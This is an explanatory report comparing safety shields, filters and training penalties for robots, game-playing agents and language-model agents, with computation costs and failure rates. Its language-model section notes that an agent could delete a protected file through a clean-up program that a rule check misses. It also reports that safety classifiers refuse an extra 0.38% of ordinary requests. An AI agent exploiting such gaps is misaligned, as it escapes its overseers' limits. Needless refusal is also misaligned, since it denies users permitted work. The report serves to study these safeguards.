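All four methods are provably safe under the researchers' assumptions, so the extra computation makes them less cautious. The times were measured on a laptop processor. On the real six-joint arm, the controller ran every 6 milliseconds (166.7 Hz). With people working beside it, the arm completed 93.7% of the motion that an unshielded arm would have completed in simulation, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment.

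Thumm and colleagues also had the arm strike a force-measuring device 100 times, with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. No measurement exceeded its limit. They entered the body part's position by hand, so these collisions did not test whether the system would locate a real person correctly. The guarantee requires a known upper limit on measurement error and delay, and they used a motion-tracking system to meet this requirement.

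A learning agent can also adapt to its shield. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes techniques that correct an action before it triggers emergency braking. On a six-joint arm, they cut interventions tenfold, to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance. An agent trained with a Lagrangian penalty instead never learned to combine good performance with fewer interventions, even after extensive tuning, although this approach had done better in a simpler test environment.

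### Families of manoeuvres computed in advance

Another approach does most of the reachability computation before deployment. The designer chooses a family of manoeuvres that each end in a stop and have a few adjustable parameters, such as speed and turning rate. A program computes where the robot could be for every parameter value, allowing for errors in following the path. During operation, the planner rules out values that could lead to a collision with an obstacle and picks the best of the rest.

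Suppose a robot holds a speed of k m/s for half a second, then brakes at 2 m/s², and may stop up to 10 centimetres past the planned point. It travels at most 0.5k + 0.25k² + 0.1 metres. If an obstacle is 1.5 metres away, any speed up to about 1.56 m/s is safe. The robot only has to solve this inequality, because the advance computation already covers its motion.

*Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) applies this idea to wheeled robots. An earlier version by the same group was safe but too slow for real-time planning, and worked only with simple vehicle models. The 2018 method plans in real time with more detailed models. It searches a continuous range of manoeuvres instead of a list, because a short list may omit the only safe option and a long one takes too much time to check.

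Holmes, Kousik and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design*, extended the approach to an arm with six degrees of freedom. They computed a reachable set for each joint in advance, and the planner combined these into a set for the whole arm during operation. This replaced a single computation over six angles and six speeds with six small ones. The arm never crashed in simulation and completed a variety of tasks on hardware.

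As with a single backup manoeuvre, the planner misses any escape manoeuvre that the designer did not include. The robot must then use the stop at the end of its last plan, which may not prevent a collision if something is moving towards it.

### Reachability tools on standard problems

The annual ARCH competition compares programs that compute reachable sets offline. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) covers nonlinear systems. One problem is to show that a car following a planned path won't hit anything despite disturbances and sensor errors. The car and its reference path have ten variables in total. Three tools completed the proof in 150 to 357 seconds, while a fourth took 27 seconds but checked only that the controller stayed within its input limits.

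The 2026 results for the same car range from 32 to 573 seconds (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The table also includes other problems from that year and a linear problem from Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

| Problem | Variables | CORA | JuliaReach | DynIbex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a planned path | 10 | 152 s | 32 s | 573 s |
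| Enzyme reactions, narrow range of starting values | 7 | 9.3 s | 1.1 s | 12 s |
| Enzyme reactions, range ten times as wide | 7 | 248 s | 0.9 s | 1,820 s |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | 571 s | 0.4 s | 1,028 s |
| Heat flow (linear) | 125,000 | 1,193 s | 3,180 s (fixed time steps only) | not entered |

For linear systems, the number of variables is a fairly weak limit, although neither tool solved a million-variable version of the heat problem. For nonlinear systems, the form of the equations and the size of the starting set can matter far more. CORA had to split the starting set of the five-variable oscillators into 13 pieces to keep the approximation error from exploding, while JuliaReach used a different set representation and solved the same problem in less than a second. On the car problem, however, JuliaReach treated the disturbances as unknown constants rather than letting them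 vary over time, which makes the check weaker.

Experts often tune the tools for these problems by hand, so the times may be shorter than an ordinary user would get. To test the tools without tuning, Althoff and colleagues generated random linear problems on the competition server. CORA solved one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, whereas JuliaReach solved none with more than 100.

The car problem took CORA about 4,000 times as long as an average check in Pek and Althoff's recorded drives, probably largely because the models differ. The competition requires rigorous bounds for a nonlinear car model with disturbances, while the online planner uses a linearised car model and relies on a controller to follow its path. The road tests are therefore important evidence that a real car can carry out the planned manoeuvres.

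A separate category of the competition covers systems controlled by neural networks. According to EasyChair's *ARCH25*, five tools were tested on 12 such problems in 2025. Fail-safe planning does not require analysing the network, because it checks the trajectory the network proposes.

### Why one manoeuvre is easier to check

Computing a full safe set requires classifying every state the system might be in as safe or unsafe. A fail-safe check only has to find one safe maneuver from the current state. If the check misses a better maneuver, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily but stays safe.

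An online reachability check takes far less computation than a full table. For a drone with 12 variables and a zonotope with 240 generators, one linear step takes about 240 × 12², or 35,000, multiplications. A hundred steps take about 3.5 million, which a computer can do in a few milliseconds. A full table for the same drone would have 10²⁴ entries.

Dense traffic reduces this advantage in two ways. The program has to predict the movements of more road users, so its computing time varies between situations, and the predicted sets may leave no free space on the road. The method in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gruber and Althoff, addresses only the first problem. It starts with a coarse model that gives a quick but cautious answer, then refines the model while time remains.

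Computation can take less time when there is less free space. In the trajectory-repair study, the repair program's computing time fell as a collision came closer, while a planner that sampled trajectories took longer. The repair program first computes the remaining safe region, so it spends no time on trajectories outside it.

Long horizons make checks harder to pass because the predicted sets grow with every second. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that the horizon must be long enough for the vehicle to reach a safe state. Gentler braking requires a longer horizon, so it makes failed checks more likely. The study used a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise. At this rate, a car needs less than four seconds to stop from 15 m/s but nine seconds from 36 m/s, a typical motorway speed.

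On a motorway, the manoeuvre can end in another safe state. *SanDRA* gives the example of switching to an adaptive cruise controller that is proven to keep a safe distance. This shortens the horizon but requires proving the controller safe beforehand.

### How much driving the tests cover

Pek and Althoff's four recorded drives total 68 kilometres and about an hour and a half, but the check never controlled the car during them. It did control the car in the 127 experiments. The three described in detail lasted only about 12 to 18 seconds each, so if the others were similar, the check has controlled this car for roughly half an hour in total. None of the 127 runs ended in a collision, but with that many runs we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 2.4% of similar runs would. Fatal crashes happen less than once in a hundred million kilometres in many countries, so direct evidence of a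 safety benefit would take far more driving. The comparison of methods for robot arms covers 90 minutes of human movement, which the researchers recorded while the arm stood still.

Even short tests can reveal problems that simulations leave out. Slow sensor processing delayed the Volkswagen van, and in the test near Munich, a car that left the mapped area disrupted the prediction. The BMW experiments also showed that a real car could follow the planned swerves, with sideways acceleration of up to 4.8 m/s².

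The tests provide much less evidence about perception, since the cut-in car existed only in software and the foam pedestrian's movements were simulated. McDermid warned in the Science Media Centre comments that the planner and the check would probably use the same sensors. If those sensors miss a pedestrian, neither the intended trajectory nor the emergency manoeuvre will avoid that person, however quickly the program computes both.

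## What is used where no exact shield or filter can be computed

The fail-safe check on the BMW relied on a map, a list of road users and a model of the car. A household robot lifting an open bag of sweets has no comparable information or model, so its designer may conclude that the only practical option is to penalise spills during training. Chen and colleagues concluded the same about heating control without a suitable model. When designers claim that penalties are the only practical option, there are often several obstacles, and more computing power would remove only some of them.

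### Four obstacles

| Obstacle | Example | Would more computing remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| No usable model | Nobody has equations for how sweets slide around in a soft bag | No, although recorded data can partly replace the equations |
| No formal definition of the unsafe states | People recognise a spill when they see one but can't write it as a formula | No |
| Too many dimensions | A full table for a drone with 12 variables has 10²⁴ entries | Hardly, because every extra variable multiplies the work |
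| Too short a deadline | A filter for a simulated miniature car took 25 times its control period | Yes |

The case for penalties is strongest when a system has all four problems. A penalty requires only a signal when something goes wrong, so the designer doesn't have to predict the accident or list the states that lead to it. The penalty also doesn't slow down the trained network.

Penalties don't fully avoid the first two obstacles. A person or a program still has to recognise violations when they happen. The agent also learns from its violations, which would be expensive or dangerous on a real robot, so designers usually train it in a simulator. A simulator is a model too, even if nobody can solve its equations, and a filter could use it to test actions before the robot takes them. The signal that triggers the penalty could also train a classifier for unsafe states. So where penalty training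 is possible, some of what a filter needs usually exists already.

### Legged and humanoid robots

Walking robots come close to having all four problems. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, call exact Hamilton-Jacobi reachability intractable for models of a whole legged robot, and add that any change in the surroundings would require a new computation. They also consider it exceedingly hard to characterise the states from which a walking robot can recover. Balance therefore depends mainly on training, while other safety requirements are split between the reward and a separate filter:

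| Requirement | Usual place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping balance and recovering from pushes | training | no usable description of the recoverable states |
| Joint limits and self-collision | reward, sometimes also a filter | designers know the robot's body before training |
| Tables, cables and other obstacles | filter | designers don't know them before deployment |

Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, tested how well training prevents self-collision in TWIST2, a learned policy that makes a humanoid copy a person's movements. When the simulated robot received a movement with crossed arms, its arms collided immediately. Correcting the movement first did not reliably prevent collisions, because the policy followed the corrected version imprecisely.

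One remedy is a filter based on barrier functions, which can act on the requested movement, the joint torques, or both. In one test, a robot made a chopping motion towards a table. The movement filter stopped the planned hand position above the surface, but the real hand overshot. The torque filter kept the hand clear and required no retraining. The method runs at more than 1,000 Hz, although 50 Hz would be enough.

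The filter is this fast because it solves one quadratic program for the current state instead of computing the full safe set. It can relax its constraints when they conflict, so Morton and colleagues describe its guarantees as soft. It also looks only one step ahead, so if a robot can pass under a bar at head height by either bending backwards or crouching forwards, the filter cannot compare where the two movements lead.

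Shirwatkar and colleagues' filter for a four-legged robot looks further ahead. When it predicts a collision, it simulates 512 variations of the next five footsteps with full physics. It runs three rounds of this, improving the starting points between rounds. Each variation covers about 150 simulation steps, so a plan takes roughly 230,000 steps. A desktop graphics card can produce three plans per second. Meanwhile, the walking policy runs at 50 Hz and follows the latest plan, so if the filter is slow, the robot follows an outdated plan but doesn't fall.

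In simulated clutter, the robot made fewer contacts with obstacles under this filter than under a barrier filter or a Hamilton-Jacobi filter that both treated it as a unicycle. It still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per episode. The filter scores each plan by subtracting a penalty for feet near obstacles and a large penalty for collisions. So it is also a penalty method, but it applies the penalty during operation, when the obstacles are known. In these experiments, the filter had an exact map of the obstacles.

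Using a barrier function on a reduced model takes less computation. *SHIELD* (2025) adds one to a learned walking controller on a Unitree G1 humanoid and learns from data how far the real robot deviates from the reduced model. In hardware experiments, it avoided collisions better than a standard filter, but its safety guarantee is only probabilistic. For humanoids, then, designers rely on training alone mostly for balance, and they have several computationally practical ways to add protection against obstacles.

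### Lookahead in Atari games

Early work on agents that act from images used video games. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe et al., 2021) defines 43 safety rules for about 30 Atari games. Some rules use the number of lives or the score, and others use the colours of certain pixels. In Assault, for example, the player's gun must not overheat, and a bar on the screen shows its temperature.

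The console has 128 bytes of memory, so a game can have up to about 10³⁰⁸ states, too many for a table. The researchers also had no readable model, because each game's logic is hidden inside the emulator, the program that imitates the console. They therefore ran trained agents from 30 starting points per game and checked every state the agents reached. All the agents violated 24 of the 43 rules, and only four rules held for every agent.

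Before each action, the shield copies the current state of the game and uses the emulator to try possible continuations a few steps ahead. With 18 actions and five steps, there are up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences. The shield usually tries far fewer because it starts with the agent's own choices and searches for alternatives only if those lead to a violation.

Looking three steps ahead was enough to enforce the rules that the researchers had considered simple. But with five steps, one type of agent still broke 26 rules in every run, and another broke 21. In Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss. A search over 100 steps would have to check up to 10¹²⁵ sequences, so faster computers would not help much.

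The method also needs an exact copy of the environment that it can rewind, which a robot in a kitchen does not have. The robot must also interpret its camera images, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

### Filters on learned world models

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict the consequences of actions. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that list will change. A filter can then look ahead in the learned model instead of in an emulator.

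*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) tested this on five Atari games. For each proposed action, the shield samples 512 possible futures, follows each for 15 steps, and uses another network to estimate the danger up to step 30. If fewer than 99% of the futures look safe, a backup policy takes over. The table shows how many violations each agent committed during 10 million training steps.

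| Game | No protection | Lagrangian penalty | Shield with world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield beat the penalty in every game, although none of the shielded agents was safe in absolute terms. In two games the penalised agent did worse than the unprotected one. Each figure comes from a single run, and all agents used fixed settings, so a better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap.

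Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of sampled futures m satisfies

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With their settings of ε = 0.09 and m = 512, δ is about 0.25, so the theorem gives a confidence of only 75%. The theorem also relies on an assumption they call quite strong, that the world model's predicted probabilities are off by at most ε divided by the number of steps, which is 0.003 for 30 steps.

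World models can also help when nobody can define failure formally. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm handle an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They recorded 1,300 attempts, labelled the images that showed a spill, and trained a classifier on the latent states. They then approximated the Hamilton-Jacobi value function in the latent space, which can be used to identify when a spill has become unavoidable, even if no sweets have fallen out yet. In one simulation, the latent state had 544 numbers, too many for a grid, so they estimated the function with reinforcement learning.

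In that simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. A policy trained with a penalty for toppling blocks still toppled them in 36% of 50 trials. Adding the filter reduced this to 20% and raised the share of trials that succeeded safely from 64% to 80%. On the real arm, tested in 15 runs per policy, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% for a policy that had learned from unsafe demonstrations. Nakamura and colleagues stress that, even with perfect optimisation, any assurance holds only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

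The training data can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When the world model was trained on data from a vehicle that never turned right, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the more dangerous error. A world model predicted that a robot entering an unfamiliar region would suddenly jump from failure to a safe state, which made a dangerous action look harmless.

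### Missing information and false alarms

A latent state may also omit what the robot has to avoid. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied a simulated ball in a maze with a block that appeared only in the camera image. They compared filters on three latent states: the one the planner used, one trained with additional safety labels, and a separate one trained only on safety labels.

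Each filter was calibrated on 598 hazardous actions kept out of training, with the threshold set at the 11th lowest of their danger scores. Fewer than 2% of these actions scored below the threshold, so if new hazards come from the same distribution, the filter will accept at most 2% of them on average.

| Latent state | Hazards accepted | Hazards from the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
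|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| With added safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate, safety labels only | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the promised 2%, but the first two accepted far more of the hazards caused by the block. This did not show in the average because walls caused most of the hazards. The researchers also compared 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position differed, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter on the separate latent state did so in 86% of pairs.

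Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with about 7% with the best filter. The 2% applies to each hazardous proposal, so a planner that made 50 independent hazardous proposals would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one past the filter. The calibration used random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the bound to a planner's actions.

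### Running time of learned filters

Filters that process images are much slower than filters that use small barriers, which run in microseconds, but many are still fast enough for real-time use. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) timed several filters with different image encoders. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai built a filter that accepts a rule in words, such as "avoid the milk box". *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that locates obstacles in the image and then solves a quadratic program. *Foresight* (2026) describes a large world model that predicts failures but does not correct them.

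| Method | Time per check | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* | 9–19 ms | 20 ms |
| Tabbara and colleagues, switching to a safe policy | 43 ms | 50 ms |
| Tabbara and colleagues, searching for the nearest safe action | 220 ms | 50 ms |
| *Your Model Already Knows* | 49 ms | 50 ms |
| *Foresight* | 183 ms | 16 control steps |

Image processing took about 42 of the 43 milliseconds in the faster version of Tabbara and colleagues' filter. In *Your Model Already Knows*, the quadratic program took only 11 of the 49 milliseconds. A faster graphics processor would shorten most of these times, so the deadline is the easiest of the four obstacles to overcome, but it would not make the filters more reliable. When Tabbara and colleagues' filter used camera images as input, collisions still occurred in 46% of episodes in a grasping task,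 down from 76%, and in 72% of episodes in a wiping task, down from 84%.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent receives a task in words and carries it out by writing text, using other programs or directing a robot. The main obstacles to an exact shield or filter are that nobody has a reliable model of how users and websites will respond and that no formula separates harmful from harmless advice. Deadlines are usually loose, because the language model often takes seconds to answer.

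Developers mainly rely on safety training, which rewards acceptable responses and penalises harmful ones. Like other penalties applied during training, it adds no separate step at run time. Its effect depends on the examples in the training data. Tabbara and colleagues found that adding safety instructions to a robot policy's prompt had little effect on its actions, and they suggest that such policies do not respond to instructions unlike those in their training data.

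A rule-checking layer inspects each action before the agent carries it out. *AgentSpec* (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, lets designers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as asking the user before the agent deletes a file. The checks take milliseconds. The layer is close to a shield that looks one step ahead. It reliably enforces what its rules cover, but if a rule covers only the delete command, a clean-up program that the agent starts may still remove the file.

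Classifiers can handle requirements that nobody can write as a rule. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added separate models that check the input and output of a language model. These increased computation by 23.7% and made the system refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced the added computation by running a small classifier on all conversations and a larger one only on suspicious ones. For example, if the small classifier adds 1% to computation and the large one adds 25% but runs on only 5% of conversations, the average increase is 2.25%. However, these classifiers evaluate the current text and don't compute whether the agent can still avoid harm later.

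For robots that take spoken commands, *CSF* (2026) applies rules that depend on the scene. In tests on a Unitree G1, the filter blocked punches that endangered a person and allowed a harmless one at a pillar. A complete call to the filter took 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds. But for one motion generator, the filter had to construct comparison movements at every stage, which increased the time to generate four seconds of motion from 1.61 to 7.60 seconds. The optimisation itself took 0.14 seconds.

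Instead of defining failure themselves, designers could ask a general vision-language model whether an image shows one. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that such models may help to label training data but are not yet reliable enough to define failure for a filter in operation. They tested eleven models on 250 images with failures and 250 without. The model with the highest overall accuracy recognised 95.2% of the harmless images but only 56.4% of the failures. Two models labelled every image harmless, and two others recognised fewer than 2% of the failures.

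### The cost of penalties

A penalty adds almost no computation per action, but it can greatly increase training time. Designers usually find the penalty's weight by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. For the platoon of cars, researchers tried at least five weights. Training the building agent took an hour and a half per run. At that rate, testing five weights with three random seeds each would take 22.5 hours.

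Rewards with several parts need more runs. For the arm that had to lift a block, Nakamura and colleagues tuned the weights for reaching, lifting, smooth motion and toppled blocks. Trying only three values for each weight would give 81 combinations. They call such tuning notoriously tedious, and the policy they chose still toppled blocks in more than a third of trials. A Lagrangian penalty adjusts its own weight, but the Atari results suggest it can need tuning too.

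Changing a learned filter's safety rule usually requires retraining, because the rule is built into the network. With a hand-written barrier, the designer may only have to change one number. Most learned filters enforce only one rule, and Tabbara and colleagues needed three to five days on a high-end graphics processor to train one filter.

Some filters avoid retraining by taking the rule as an input. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user provide an image of the situation to avoid. Tabbara and colleagues' filter takes a sentence instead, but it worked less well with objects it had not seen in training. In a grasping task, the robot hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs with familiar objects and 52% with unfamiliar ones.

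The comparison also depends on how long the agent will operate. A filter that takes 43 of every 50 milliseconds occupies its processor 86% of the time the robot is running. If a cheap robot will do the same task for years under a fixed rule, a few days of extra training may cost much less than putting a graphics processor on every unit.

### Intermediate options and lost guarantees

These cases suggest that designers nearly always have a practical option between a penalty and an exact shield. They can filter only the few variables that matter most for safety, train a filter on recorded data, or switch to a backup policy when a proposed action looks dangerous.

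One early example even keeps a formal guarantee. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, approximate a trained neural network with a much simpler formula. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, their program found the control input

$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

It then proved that this formula keeps the pendulum within a safe region. During operation, the network stays in control as long as its action would keep the pendulum in that region, and otherwise the formula takes over. Running both adds at most a few percent to the computing time. The proof does not involve the network, so the network can be any size. But the method needs equations of motion and a formal definition of failure, so it does not remove the first two obstacles.

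Most of the other options weaken or give up the guarantee that justified the cost of a shield:

| Option | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Barrier on a simplified model | safety if the real system follows the model closely enough |
| Short lookahead in a simulator | no violation within the lookahead, if a safe sequence exists and the simulator is exact |
| Calibrated learned filter | an average error rate on hazards like those in the calibration data |
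| Rule check on single actions | compliance with the written rule |
| Penalty | nothing for any single action |

Designers have to compare a learned filter that has no guarantee with the penalty by measured failure rates. The filter often has the lower rate, as it did in the Atari games and on the robot arm, and designers can combine the two. The penalty can still be the best choice if the filter refuses too many safe actions, needs too much computation, or depends on a latent state that omits the hazard.

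Even where a penalty is the only computationally feasible method, it may not be an adequate substitute for a shield, because the acceptable failure rate depends on the harm a failure causes. If a robot lifted 100 fragile objects a day at the failure rates from the block task, it would knock something over 36 times with the penalty alone and 20 times with the filter added. Neither rate would be acceptable in a shop, but an office can tolerate a heating system that sometimes leaves a room slightly too cold.

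If neither a penalty nor a filter that is feasible to compute is safe enough, the designer can restrict the task. A robot can move more slowly, work behind a fence or wait for human approval. These measures reduce performance but don't require more computation. For example, the robot arm that stopped whenever a person came near its base needed hardly any computation but completed only a small part of its planned motion.
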